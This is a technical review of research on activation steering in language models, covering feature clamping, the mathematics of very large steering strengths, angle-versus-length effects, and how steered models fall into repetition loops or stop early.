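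It isn't clear that clamping could work this way. A feature's activation is never negative, so Anthropic's kind of clamp, set at 8.5, never adds more than 8.5. It therefore can't counteract suppression that cancels a plain addition of 8.5. A clamp that fixed the activation's whole component along the steering vector could, because that component can be negative and the clamp would then add more than 8.5. Neither kind could undo suppression in later layers.

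A later paper, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, partly tests the suppression explanation in a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. It identifies 26 features whose activity differs between on-topic and off-topic replies. Holding all 26 at zero reduced the share of steered replies in which the model openly restarted its answer from 7.4% to 5.5%. Zeroing random features did not reduce it, so some features do help that model recover from steering. However, only about half of the 26 were more active on off-topic text, where a suppressor should be active, and the experiment doesn't show that they act against the steered feature itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model Louapre used, fewer than 1% of replies contained a successful restart. If suppression explains the clamping result, it must mostly work without the model openly restarting its answer.

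### Steering eight features at once

Real text about the Eiffel Tower activates several features together, so steering with only one of them could produce activations unlike those from real text, even at a modest strength. If this mismatch is what damages fluency, dividing the steering strength among several tower features should reduce the damage.

Louapre found 19 features that clearly referred to the tower and kept the eight in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. Testing every combination of strengths for the eight features would have taken far too long, so an optimisation program tried one combination at a time, estimated statistically how the score depends on the strengths, and used that estimate to choose the next one.

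With eight features, fluency and instruction following improved, but the concept score fell slightly, and the harmonic mean was only marginally better than with one clamped feature and the repetition penalty. Louapre suggests two possible reasons for the small gain. The eight features may be redundant, since those in layers 15 and 19 share several of their top examples, or the noisy scores may have kept the program from finding the best combination.

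The choice of features also limits the test. Louapre discarded candidates that stood for Paris, towers or famous landmarks in general, though these features would normally rise together with the Eiffel Tower feature. The test steered eight versions of the same concept without these related features, so it does not rule out the off-distribution explanation. A fairer test would raise the related features too, in the proportions that ordinary text about the tower produces.

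### Why AxBench found the opposite about clamping

On the Gemma 2 models, AxBench found clamping less effective than adding. Its autoencoder features also did worse overall than Louapre's, with a harmonic mean of about 0.2, compared with 0.9 for prompting. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 80% of its feature-steered answers must have scored zero on at least one criterion. The two studies used different models, autoencoders and concepts, and Louapre worked with one hand-picked feature. Any of these differences may explain why the studies disagree about clamping.

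Clamping can work on Gemma. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) clamped features of Gemma 2 9B in the same way as Templeton and colleagues. Their method differed from AxBench's in several ways. They labelled features by checking which ones became active on forum posts with a given user tag, such as "baseball", and screened out features with little predicted effect on the output. They also used autoencoders with far fewer features active at once, and chose the strength for each feature separately from 20 candidate values. Their features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but prompting remained better.

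The labelling method, which also decides which features to use, probably contributed most. When Jørgensen and Hansen evaluated 100 random features with their existing Neuronpedia labels, the results were about as poor as in AxBench. The sparser autoencoders made little difference, and the screening helped only modestly. They didn't try adding instead of clamping, so the direct disagreement with Louapre is unresolved.

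Some of the low scores may also come from judging errors. Jørgensen and Hansen found that AxBench's method gave a concept score of zero to some text that fully matched the steered topic, and Louapre noticed that a mention of Paris or a large metal structure sometimes didn't count. Such errors could make steering look less effective than it is, but they don't explain the loss of fluency. Even after getting better results, Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "*controlled* damage" to a model, more useful in research than in a product.

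### Why could Claude take a stronger push?

Anthropic clamped features of Claude 3 Sonnet at 5 to 10 times their observed maximum. For the Eiffel Tower feature, this would mean values of about 24 to 48, but Louapre found that anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. The best value, 8.5, was only 1.8 times the feature's maximum, and Louapre does not explain the difference.

Llama and Sonnet may have differed much less than the multiples of each feature's maximum suggest, because those multiples don't measure how large the push is compared with the activation. In Llama, the tower feature's maximum is about a third of the typical activation length at layer 15, so ten times the maximum is a relative push of 3.2. If the bridge feature's maximum in Sonnet were only a twentieth of the activation length, ten times that maximum would be a relative push of 0.5, close to the best setting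 in Llama. Anthropic's multiples alone can't show whether this was the case.

Feature selection could account for some of the rest. Anthropic chose its bridge feature from millions for a public demo because it worked so well, while Louapre had one candidate in layer 15 of Llama. Jørgensen and Hansen got better scores from carefully chosen features, which also suggests that selection matters.

Claude 3 Sonnet is also a much larger model, but the effect of size is harder to judge because no one has steered a small and a large model towards the same concept at the same relative strength and compared the damage. Claude's tolerance was also only partial. In tests by Durmus and colleagues, its accuracy fell well before its sentences broke down. Ronge and colleagues add that high accuracy at lower strengths doesn't show that steering works there, since a feature with little influence on the output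 would also leave accuracy high.

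## What theory and eleven models show about very large strengths

Louapre raised the strength to about 14, where the added vector was almost as long as the activation it changed. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out mathematically what happens as the strength keeps growing, then tested eleven models, mostly at strengths of up to 200. Most of their vectors didn't have length 1, so their strengths can't be compared directly with Louapre's.

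Their 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML contains a proof about real transformers as steering strength grows without limit. It also analyses a much simpler model to describe how the output changes as the strength increases.

### Why the prompt drops out

Steering at a middle layer changes the activation from h to h + αv. Because of normalisation, the attention and feed-forward parts of every later layer receive inputs of about the same length however large α is. Inputs of limited size produce outputs of limited size. If R(α) stands for everything the later layers add, R(α) therefore stays below some fixed bound. The final activation is:

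h + αv + R(α)

Only the middle term keeps growing. Normalisation ignores overall scale, so we can divide everything by α without changing the result:

N(h + αv + R(α)) = N(v + (h + R(α))/α)

The fraction shrinks towards zero as α grows, which leaves N(v). To get the token scores, the model multiplies this by Wᵀ, where W is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary:

scores → N(v)Wᵀ

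The prompt can affect the scores only through h and R(α), and neither appears in the limit, so the limiting scores are the same after a request for a recipe as after a question about tax law. With a large negative strength, the scores approach N(−v)Wᵀ instead.

The proof assumes that the researcher adds v at every position. An unsteered position has no term that grows with α, so the prompt can still affect the token that follows it. This fits Turner and colleagues' anger experiment, in which GPT-2-XL still wrote readable text when steered very strongly at only two positions.

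### A three-word example

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The steering vector is v = (1, 0), the prompt produces h = (0, 3), and there are no later layers. Normalisation rescales every activation to length √2. The vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in W are (2, 0) for "bridge", (1.5, 1) for "tower" and (0, 2) for "the".

At a strength of 3 the activation is (3, 3), which normalises to (1, 1). Multiplying by each token's row and adding up gives scores of 2 for "bridge", 2.5 for "tower" and 2 for "the". The exponentials of these scores are 7.4, 12.2 and 7.4, so "tower" gets 12.2 / 27.0, or 45%. The same calculation at other strengths gives:

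| Strength | Normalised activation | "bridge" | "tower" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1.41) | 5% | 19% | 77% |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| 30 | (1.41, 0.14) | 61% | 35% | 5% |
| Unlimited | (1.41, 0) | 64% | 32% | 4% |

"Bridge" points straight along v, and its probability rises throughout. "Tower" points partly along v, so its probability rises at first, peaks at about 46% near a strength of 3.8, and then falls as "bridge" becomes more likely. A different prompt would change the first row of the table but not the last.

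In the limit of very large steering strength, the model assigns the same probabilities to the next token, whatever came before it. If the software always picks the most likely token, the output is "bridge bridge bridge". If it samples at random, the output is a jumble in which about two-thirds of the words are "bridge".

### Why most tokens rise and then fall

The simpler model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse has one activation for each context and one row of numbers for each token. It has no normalisation and no layers after the steered one, and they assume it has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

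The important quantity is a token's log-odds, M. This is the token's average log-probability after texts that show the concept, minus its average log-probability after the contrasting texts. If "happy" has a probability of 0.02 after joyful texts and 0.002 after the others, M is ln 10, or about 2.3. Steering then reweights each token's original probability p:

steered probability ∝ p × e^(αM)

With M = 2.3, each extra unit of strength multiplies the weight of "happy" by about 10. But its probability may still fall, because probabilities must add up to 1 and the weights of other tokens may be growing faster.

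A token's probability rises with α as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Increasing α moves probability towards tokens with higher M, so this average rises too. Once the average passes a token's M, that token's probability keeps falling. Most tokens' probabilities therefore have exactly one peak. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probabilities rise throughout, and those with the lowest M, whose probabilities fall throughout.

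Suppose the three words keep their starting probabilities and have log-odds of 2 for "bridge", 1.5 for "tower" and 0 for the third. The average M starts at 0.37, which is below 1.5, so "tower" rises at first. It peaks at 54% at a strength of about 2, when the average reaches 1.5. By a strength of 10, "tower" has fallen to 3% and "bridge" has 97%. Without normalisation, the probability of "bridge" approaches 100%, whereas in the table above it stops at 64%.

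Tokens outside the target concept have log-odds of zero or less in this model, so they peak before the target tokens do. This suggests a useful range of strengths where unrelated words are already fading but no single word has taken over. The range depends on the prompt, because the prompt sets the starting probabilities. This may partly explain why Louapre's request for business ideas needed more steering than "Who are you?".

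### An S-shaped rise for the concept

The total probability of the target concept, F, is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in the simpler model F always rises with strength, along an S-shaped curve. Suppose F starts at 1% and the concept's tokens have log-odds 2.3 higher than all other tokens. Each unit of strength then multiplies the odds F/(1 − F) by 10, so F is 9%, 50%, 91% and 99% at strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4. Most of the change falls between strengths 1 and 3, which could look like a sudden threshold in an experiment.

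The probability of other concepts can rise at first, but under the formula it goes to zero as the strength grows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write in their summary of the theorem that some of these concepts return to their unsteered probability, which contradicts their proof.

Two other teams measured how a concept's odds change in real models. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether it would say various statements, some of them typical of traits such as narcissism. They varied both the steering strength and N, the number of example answers in the prompt. A simple sum predicted the log-odds of an answer that matched the trait:

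log-odds = b + aα + cN^k

Here a, b, c and k are constants fitted to the data. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. So adding examples and adding steering are partly interchangeable, and a small change in either can change the model's answer when the odds are near even.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted only strengths from −3 to 3 for some traits and −1.5 to 1.5 for others, because the steady relationship broke down at larger strengths. They also measured only the probabilities of fixed one-word answers, such as "Yes" and "No", which can't show whether longer answers would still have been readable.

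In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B beyond the steady range and compared the probabilities of two matched answers, one showing the concept and one its opposite. As the strength increased, the log-odds first rose in a straight line, then flattened out. In the simpler model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the target concept's log-odds never flatten. Normalisation can explain the difference, because it keeps every token's score within bounds and so limits how far apart the log-odds of two answers can get.

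### What steering costs in prediction

For small strengths, the simpler model gives a formula for how much steering harms prediction:

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½Vα²

V is the variance of M among the likely next tokens, averaged over all contexts. The formula has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest cross-entropy it can reach on its training text, so the curve is flat at α = 0 and rises on both sides. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the increase in cross-entropy, and steering away from the concept raises it about as much as steering towards it.

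Steering is harmful when M varies among the likely next tokens. If they all have the same M, steering multiplies their weights equally and their probabilities don't change. But if a concept word and an ordinary word are both likely, steering favours the concept word, even where the text continues with the ordinary one.

An earlier paper, *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024), had found the same α² trend in experiments, as well as an S-shaped rise in the concept. But it wasn't clear whether the α² trend was meant to hold only near zero. It fails at large strengths because cross-entropy levels off. In the three-word example, the cross-entropy for "the" is 0.4 bits without steering. It never exceeds 4.7 bits, because the probability of "the" never drops below 4%. Cross-entropy levels off because of normalisation. In the simpler model, which has no normalisation, it would keep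 growing roughly in a straight line.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found both the flat-bottomed curve and the levelling-off in all the models they tested. Once cross-entropy has levelled off, increasing the strength does little more harm, but by then the model's predictions hardly depend on the text.

### Eleven models and twelve concepts

The team trained the smallest model itself, a one-layer network with 9 million parameters. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3 and three of Qwen 3, plus Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The twelve concepts included moods such as joy, habits such as lying and subjects such as maths.

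For each combination of model, concept, layer and prompt, the team took the eight most likely next tokens at a strength of 200 and looked at their probabilities at lower strengths. As strength increased to 200, most of the probabilities rose, peaked and started to fall, and a few rose the whole way. This matches the theorem, although choosing tokens that are still likely at 200 leaves out any that peaked early and then became very unlikely.

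Many of the likeliest tokens at a strength of 200 clearly belonged to the concept:

| Concept | Some of the likeliest next tokens |
|---|---|
| Joy | happiness, ecstatic, joyful, laughter |
| Medical | cardiovascular, neurological, clinical, patients |
| Math | algebra, infinite, geometric, Pythagorean |
| Sycophancy | you, superior, brilliant, admiring |
| Apathetic | okay, yeah, whatnot, probably |
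| Lying | absurd, thieves, truth, spiritual |

The lists are selections from several models and show only whole words. Models that split words into smaller tokens favoured pieces such as "happ". The lists still support the limit formula, because they show that a steering vector can make recognisable words likely even when the prompt no longer has any effect. But at a strength of −200, the most likely tokens were unrelated to the steered concept.

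The most likely tokens were also less often related to the concept when the vectors came from early layers. This makes sense because the contribution of the later layers becomes negligible at unlimited strength, so the limit formula applies W directly to v. An early vector may only turn into words about joy after those layers have processed it.

*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) describes a related test with vectors trained to reproduce the benefits of reinforcement learning. The researchers normalised each vector and applied W directly, as in the limit formula. Vectors from layers near the output concentrated probability on a few tokens, while those from lower and middle layers spread it over many but improved the model more. So the tokens a vector favours in the limit can be a poor guide to what it does at useful strengths.

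The simpler model also predicted the shape of the curves better than it predicted which tokens would dominate. At the last layer, the dominant tokens were those with extreme log-odds, as the theorem requires, but at middle layers they generally weren't.

The team measured the concept's probability in whole answers by sampling 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and having Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. They call the predicted S-shape "more often true than false", though it was less clear for early layers, for Llama 2 and for harder concepts such as lying.

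Some of the exceptions occurred because, for certain layers and concepts, the most likely token over a range of strengths was a hyphen or a full stop. The output then degenerated without containing any concept words. The theory allows this in a real model, because the scores depend on the sum of v, h and the later layers' output, and that sum can give a hyphen the highest score.

Other exceptions were judging errors. When the team steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", the concept seemed to appear early, dip and then rise again. The early answers contained words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions with examples removed most of the early spike.

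The judge's original instructions were also to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. An unreadable answer could therefore score high if it contained related words.

### Where the limit argument stops

The limit argument explains well why a model ignores the prompt, and why it repeats one token when that token's probability is high enough. But Louapre's Llama had probably not reached this limit when it produced "E E E E", because applying W directly to the tower direction gives higher scores to tokens such as " lump" and " stalk" than to "E".

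The argument doesn't explain phrase loops. To write "I am the tower and I am the tower", a model has to produce "am" after "I" and "the" after "am", so it must still be using earlier tokens to choose the next one. In the limit of very large steering strengths, its choices no longer depend on earlier tokens.

The proof is also of little use at moderate strengths. Louapre's rule is that an activation's length roughly equals its layer number, so at a strength of 8.5 the tower vector is only about a quarter as long as the activation at Llama's last layer, layer 32. Fluency had already dropped sharply at that strength, even though h and the later layers' output still made up most of the final activation. The proof limits the size of the later layers' output but doesn't show that the output remains sensible.

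Xu and colleagues suggest that damage occurs at these strengths because the later layers work reliably only on activations close to those that training produced, and steering gradually moves activations away from that region. Curves based on this idea fit their measurements closely. But Xu and colleagues assumed that reliability falls with distance when they derived the curves, so the close fit is only indirect evidence for their explanation.

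A model can also lose track of the prompt while still writing fluently. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that steering the attention queries of Llama 3.1 8B weakened the model's focus on important parts of the prompt. Attention queries are the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Given a school maths problem that stated the price of a pizza, the steered model wrote that "the cost of the pizza is not provided". Adding a vector to the residual stream also changes the queries in later layers, so ordinary steering might cause the same error well before the vector dominates the final activation.

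Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the simpler model. It treats each concept as a separate set of words and assumes that every context contains words from only one set. This assumption is plausible for capital letters, one of their examples, but there is no set of words that only liars use. This may be why the curves for lying were less clean than those for joy.

### Separating angle from length

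Adding αv to an activation h turns it towards v and changes its length. If αv is at right angles to h and equally long, the sum points 45 degrees away from h and is 1.41 times as long. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) changed the angle and the length separately to see the effect of each. They steered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters towards truthfulness, positive sentiment and non-toxic language, at a layer three quarters of the way through each model.

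They first trained simple classifiers to recognise a concept from an activation, to find where the models store the concepts. On movie-review sentences, a classifier for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was right 92.5% of the time with the full activation, 92.4% with only its direction and 53.4% with only its length. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The other models and concepts showed the same pattern, so nearly all the information about these concepts is in the direction.

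To test the effect of activation length, Aparin and Gaintseva turned every token's activation to the same angle from v, then either kept its original length or changed it by a fixed percentage. They measured the angle by its cosine, which is 0 when the activation is at right angles to v and 1 when it points along v. The table shows averages over models and datasets. Perplexity is relative to the unsteered model, and the gain is the improvement on the steered task in percentage points.

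| Cosine with v | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Gain, original length | Gain, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10× | 1.12× | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71× | 1.69× | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98× | 6.21× | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8× | 83.5× | 3.5 | 4.8 |

The angle caused most of the damage. Raising the cosine from 0.3 to 0.5 hardly improved the task result but made perplexity several times worse, and at 0.7 the task result fell as well. Making the activation 20% longer nearly halved perplexity at 0.7 and was the best of the four lengths tested in every run at that angle, but perplexity was still more than 80 times as high as without steering.

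The effect of length is surprising because the next layer normalises it away. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information besides the concept. A more specific explanation comes from the residual stream. The next layer's attention part receives the same normalised input whether or not the activation is 20% longer, so it adds the same output, but that output is a smaller share of a longer sum. Extra length therefore weakens the later layers' response to the steered activation. If part of that response is harmful, perplexity should improve. But extra length couldn't help indefinitely, because at some point it would also outweigh the later layers' useful work. The experiment didn't test increases above 20%.

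Restoring the activation's original length after steering isn't a reliable safeguard either. When Aparin and Gaintseva added a fixed vector and then shrank the result to that length, the model behaved much as it did without the shrinking. Eshraghi and colleagues used the same kind of shrinking as one of three safeguards, so the benefit they saw may have come mostly from the other two.

How far each token's activation turns seems to matter more. At strong settings, turning every activation by the same angle raised perplexity far more than adding a fixed vector with the same average effect, even when both methods kept the original lengths. A fixed vector turns long activations less than short ones. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of the prompt often has a much longer activation than the rest, so adding a fixed vector hardly turns it, while the fixed-angle method turns it as much as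 any other. Disturbing that token could account for some of the extra damage, but Aparin and Gaintseva didn't test this separately.

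## Looping and early stopping: collapse in Llama 3.1 8B and its causes

Analyzing what happens as steering strength becomes very large can explain why a model repeats a single token, but not why it repeats whole phrases or stops after a few words.

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, from the ICML 2026 programme, examines looping and early stopping. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with CAA vectors for seven behaviours relevant to AI alignment and had it write open-ended answers. They used numerical criteria to sort the broken answers into repetition collapse and truncation collapse. Collapse set in abruptly under certain conditions. How easily it happened depended on the steering strength, the behaviour, and whether they steered towards or away from that behaviour. When they steered only the early tokens, collapse became rarer and the steering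 still worked.

The study's abstract gives no thresholds or collapse rates. But other teams have measured similar effects in Llama 3.1 8B and comparable models, and several have looked for the cause of loops.

### Telling collapse from a short or repetitive answer

*Agent MechSuits* (2026) uses a language model to check the transcripts of steered agents for two kinds of collapse. In a loop, the agent repeats a sentence or phrase at least three times with at most minor changes. In a truncation, the output breaks off mid-sentence and no later step produces a complete sentence. Refusals don't count as collapse, and neither do short answers whose last sentence is complete.

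*Steering Under Compression* (2026) instead counts an answer as a failure if its repetition ratio is above 0.5, if the same run of tokens keeps repeating back to back, or if the model hasn't produced its end marker within 2,048 tokens. *Agent MechSuits*, by contrast, counts stopping too early as a failure.

If a user asks for an essay and the model replies "Yes.", the judge in *Agent MechSuits* would let it pass, but a minimum length would catch it. An answer that reaches the software's length limit also breaks off mid-sentence, so researchers need to check whether the model produced the end marker itself. Short answers have little room for repetition, so if steering makes many answers stop early, the average repetition rate can fall while the output gets worse.

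Repetition caused by steering is even harder to measure in conversations, because some repetition builds up naturally as a conversation gets longer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures how many sentences closely resemble one from an earlier turn and how many four-token runs have appeared before. Both numbers rise with length even without steering, so the paper also reports them for an unsteered model.

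### Why collapse looks sudden

Eshraghi and colleagues raised the steering strength step by step on Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The intended effect grew and then levelled off. Perplexity stayed stable at low strengths, then rose sharply, along with repetition of three- and four-token sequences. They chose strengths just below this point for their other experiments. They steered with sparse-autoencoder features, so the abrupt onset isn't unique to CAA.

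Simple arithmetic can produce such a jump even if the disturbance grows smoothly. Suppose a steered model has a constant chance r of falling into a loop at each token, and never gets out again. The share of answers that loop within n tokens is then:

share looping = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Steered tokens | r = 0.1% | r = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3% | 28% |
| 128 | 12% | 72% |
| 256 | 23% | 92% |
| 512 | 40% | 99% |

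If a slightly higher strength raises r, the chance of a loop starting at each token, from 0.1% to 1%, the share of 256-token answers that loop rises from 23% to 92%. These numbers are invented, and real loops sometimes end, but the same reasoning suggests that longer answers should collapse more often at the same strength. Many steering experiments generate fewer than 128 tokens per answer, so they probably miss many late loops.

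Other signs of trouble also appear before loops. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models while they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. Above a strength of 2 in either direction, quality fell substantially in all the models, in two stages.

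The models first invented facts that suited the steering. This happened much more with sentiment than with readability, presumably because you can simplify a sentence without changing what it reports, while a cheerful summary of a grim article needs good news that the article doesn't contain. At higher strengths, the models repeated words closely associated with the steering vector. A repetition rate would miss the invented facts, and perplexity could too, because an invented fact can be fluent. Braun and colleagues therefore also compared the summaries with reference summaries.

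Larger models stayed coherent and faithful at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones. Size itself may not be the reason, because each model had its own vectors, and the same strength may have been a proportionally smaller change in the larger models.

### Why the direction matters

*Model vs. User* (2026) shows how unevenly loops occur. The researchers used CAA to steer models towards one of two opposed values in multi-turn conversations. Steering a Qwen model towards security raised its repetition score from 0.09 to about 0.7, while steering it towards the opposite value, self-direction, left the score unchanged. In a second pair of values, steering towards power raised repetition (to 0.33 and 0.46 in two conditions), but steering towards universalism did not. Llama 3.1 8B's repetition score reached 0.27 to 0.40 in the four conditions where its coherence collapsed.

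At the same strength, the push is equally long in both directions, so its length can't explain why only one of them causes loops.

Steering may disrupt the model more in one direction than the other because activations already lean to one side. In an exaggerated example with two numbers, the activation is (6, 8), the steering vector is (1, 0) and the strength is 10. Adding gives (16, 8), which turns the activation by 27 degrees. Subtracting gives (−4, 8), which turns it by 63 degrees. Since later layers mainly respond to direction, subtracting could be far more disruptive. Ordinary text may also produce many activations on one side and few on the other, so that the same push moves activations out of their usual range sooner in one direction.

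Differences between behaviours are harder to interpret. Steering towards toxicity damaged the summaries most. Llama 8B's quality dropped markedly above a strength of 1, but its text became toxic only from about 2. At high strengths the models often repeated toxic keywords in loops. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the steering has to override. But they didn't scale their vectors to a common length, so the toxicity vector may have been longer than the others.

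They also tried combining steering with a prompt that encouraged toxic language. In Llama 3B, this produced toxic summaries at moderate strengths without a complete breakdown. Neither method achieved this alone. Toxic output therefore doesn't have to loop, and the loops seem to come from the strength needed to produce it by steering alone.

### How an answer ends too early

Researchers have studied the cause of truncation much less than the cause of loops. A model ends its answer by generating an end marker, a token with its own probability at each step, and steering may cause truncation by raising that probability. If the probability is a constant q, an answer is on average 1/q tokens long, so raising q from 0.5% to 5% cuts the average from 200 tokens to 20.

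Unsteered models give the end marker almost no chance in mid-sentence and a high one when the answer is complete. Steering could reduce this difference. A 5% chance of the end marker at every token would cut most answers short, even though a sensible word might still be the most likely choice each time. The damage would depend on the sampling rule, because software that always picks the most likely token would never pick the end marker in that case.

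An answer that stops early can't go on to loop, so a change that makes early stopping rarer may lead to more looping. This is a good reason to report both kinds of collapse.

Steering can presumably also make the end marker less likely, so that the model keeps generating text. *Steering Under Compression* steers the length of a model's reasoning with a vector made from wordy and terse answers to the same prompts. It excludes failed answers from the median length because a loop that ran to the 2,048-token limit would otherwise look like a large increase in reasoning length.

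### Steering only the first tokens

By the formula above, when r is 1%, steering only 32 tokens of a 256-token answer would reduce the share of answers that loop from 92% to 28%, provided the model starts no loops after steering stops. This could explain why early-token steering reduced collapse in the ICML study. Whether early-token steering also keeps the intended effect depends on the task.

Eshraghi and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2 2B, with answers of up to 128 tokens. In one version, they steered either the whole opening of an answer or none of it, and in the other, they steered randomly chosen tokens throughout. The table compares the results when the opening was steered in about 90% of answers. The last two columns show the drop in toxicity and the rise in the probability of fear, as measured by classifiers.

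| Tokens steered | Share of all tokens | Less toxicity | More fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, throughout | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| Random, throughout | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| First 64 | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |
| First 32 | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |

Steering only the first 32 tokens kept most of the reduction in toxicity but just over a quarter of the increase in fear. A civil opening may keep the rest of a text civil, while a frightened tone may fade without continued steering. Steering the first tokens worked about as well as steering a similar share of tokens chosen at random, given the spread of the results. So the benefit may come mostly from steering fewer tokens, not from steering the early ones in particular.

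The experiment provides weaker evidence about loops because the team used a repetition penalty as one of its safeguards. Even so, steering a larger share of tokens increased repetition with opening windows, as it had with random tokens. The team also found that the best strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls, so stronger steering may undo some of the fluency gained by using a short window.

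### Neurons and features that make a model repeat itself

Induction heads, the best-known copying components in language models, may help explain why a disturbed model loops instead of producing some other kind of nonsense. They are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and favour whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Gustave Eiffel" and the model has just written "Gustave" again, an induction head makes "Eiffel" more likely. This is useful for names and quotations. But once a sentence has appeared twice, every token in it has an earlier copy, and favouring the token that followed each copy makes the sentence more likely to appear a third time.

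Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for such a mechanism in the feed-forward parts. A neuron here is a single number inside a feed-forward part that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its value. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four small models and compared every neuron's average value over the 30 tokens before the loop began and the 30 tokens after. The values of a few neurons rose sharply, and those that rose most kept rising as the loop went on. Most of these neurons were in the last layer, with a second group around the middle.

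They then took 100 texts without loops and added 1.0 to the activations of these neurons from the 51st token on. This is a form of activation steering, since raising a neuron by 1.0 adds its vector to the residual stream. More texts looped when they raised more neurons. In one example, Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sink drains. It finished its sentence normally, then began to repeat sentences it had written before the intervention. The intervention had made the model copy its context rather than making one particular token more likely.

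Two other results count against treating the repetition neurons as a simple on-off switch for looping. Setting them to zero when a loop began reduced the number of looping texts by only about 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Increasing the activation of randomly chosen neurons also caused many loops, although fewer than doing the same to the repetition neurons. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that an unstable internal state can cause repetition by itself.

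The link between repetition neurons and induction heads is also uncertain. In Gemma-2B, the layers with many repetition neurons partly overlap with those with many induction heads, but in Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.2 3B they mostly don't. Even where they overlap, being in the same layer is only weak evidence that the neurons and heads work together.

A later study by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, searched for features instead of neurons and included Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers first looked for the layers that contribute most to continuing a text such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack" with another "Jack". They then activated one feature at a time in those layers while the model answered questions, and kept the features that raised a repetition score to 0.4 or more. The table shows the scores for layer 24 of Llama.

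| Intervention | Questions asking for lists | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| All repetition features activated | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| As many other features activated | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Repetition features switched off | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The selection of features partly guarantees the contrast between the second and third rows, because the team defined repetition features as those that cause repetition and took the comparison features from those that don't. The last row is better evidence, because the team didn't choose features by the effect of switching them off. It shows that the repetition features contribute to repetition in unsteered answers, at least when the question asks for a list.

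The features that turned up for more than one set of questions mostly concerned names, times and mathematics. Yao and colleagues didn't find one clear feature for "repeat the last phrase". A model that is continually pushed towards names may repeat names for the same reason that Golden Gate Claude kept returning to its bridge. The score can't distinguish this from a true loop, because it counts repeated single words, which also occur in a fluent answer fixated on one subject.

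### How a model feeds on its own damaged text

Whatever starts a loop, the repeated text then becomes part of the model's input. An art installation tested the effect of this unusually directly. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B Instruct endlessly continue Joseph Conrad's novella about a steamer that sails into a storm. They gave the model only the story's latest passages each time and steered it between calm and storm.

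A separate test used stretches of ten passages from these runs and had the model write the next passage without steering. A second language model judged whether each passage was clean or degenerate. The continuation was clean 82% of the time after ten clean passages, but only 28% of the time after ten degenerate ones. The test included 200 stretches at each level from zero to ten degenerate passages, so it is solid evidence about the effect of context.

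The fall from 82% to 28% reflects more than looping, because the judge also counted a passage as degenerate if the story left its setting or the model started talking like an assistant. If the previous ten passages have moved the ship's mate to a snowfield, a model that continues faithfully will keep the story there. Part of the fall therefore comes from the model correctly continuing bad input.

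Wei and colleagues also tried to rescue such texts. When a classifier detected degeneration from the model's activations, the model generated the continuation again, up to eight times. This raised the share of clean continuations by about 15 percentage points on average. The gain was 19 points when the context was mostly assistant talk, but only 5 when it was mostly incoherent language, the category that includes loops.

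Feedback also explains why loops can persist despite penalties. A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount from a token's score for each time the token has appeared, so it grows with every repeat, unlike the repetition penalty that Louapre used. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B could still lock into a loop temporarily as late as the 86th repetition before this growing penalty overcame it. The model's preference for the next repeat must also have been growing, or at least been very large.

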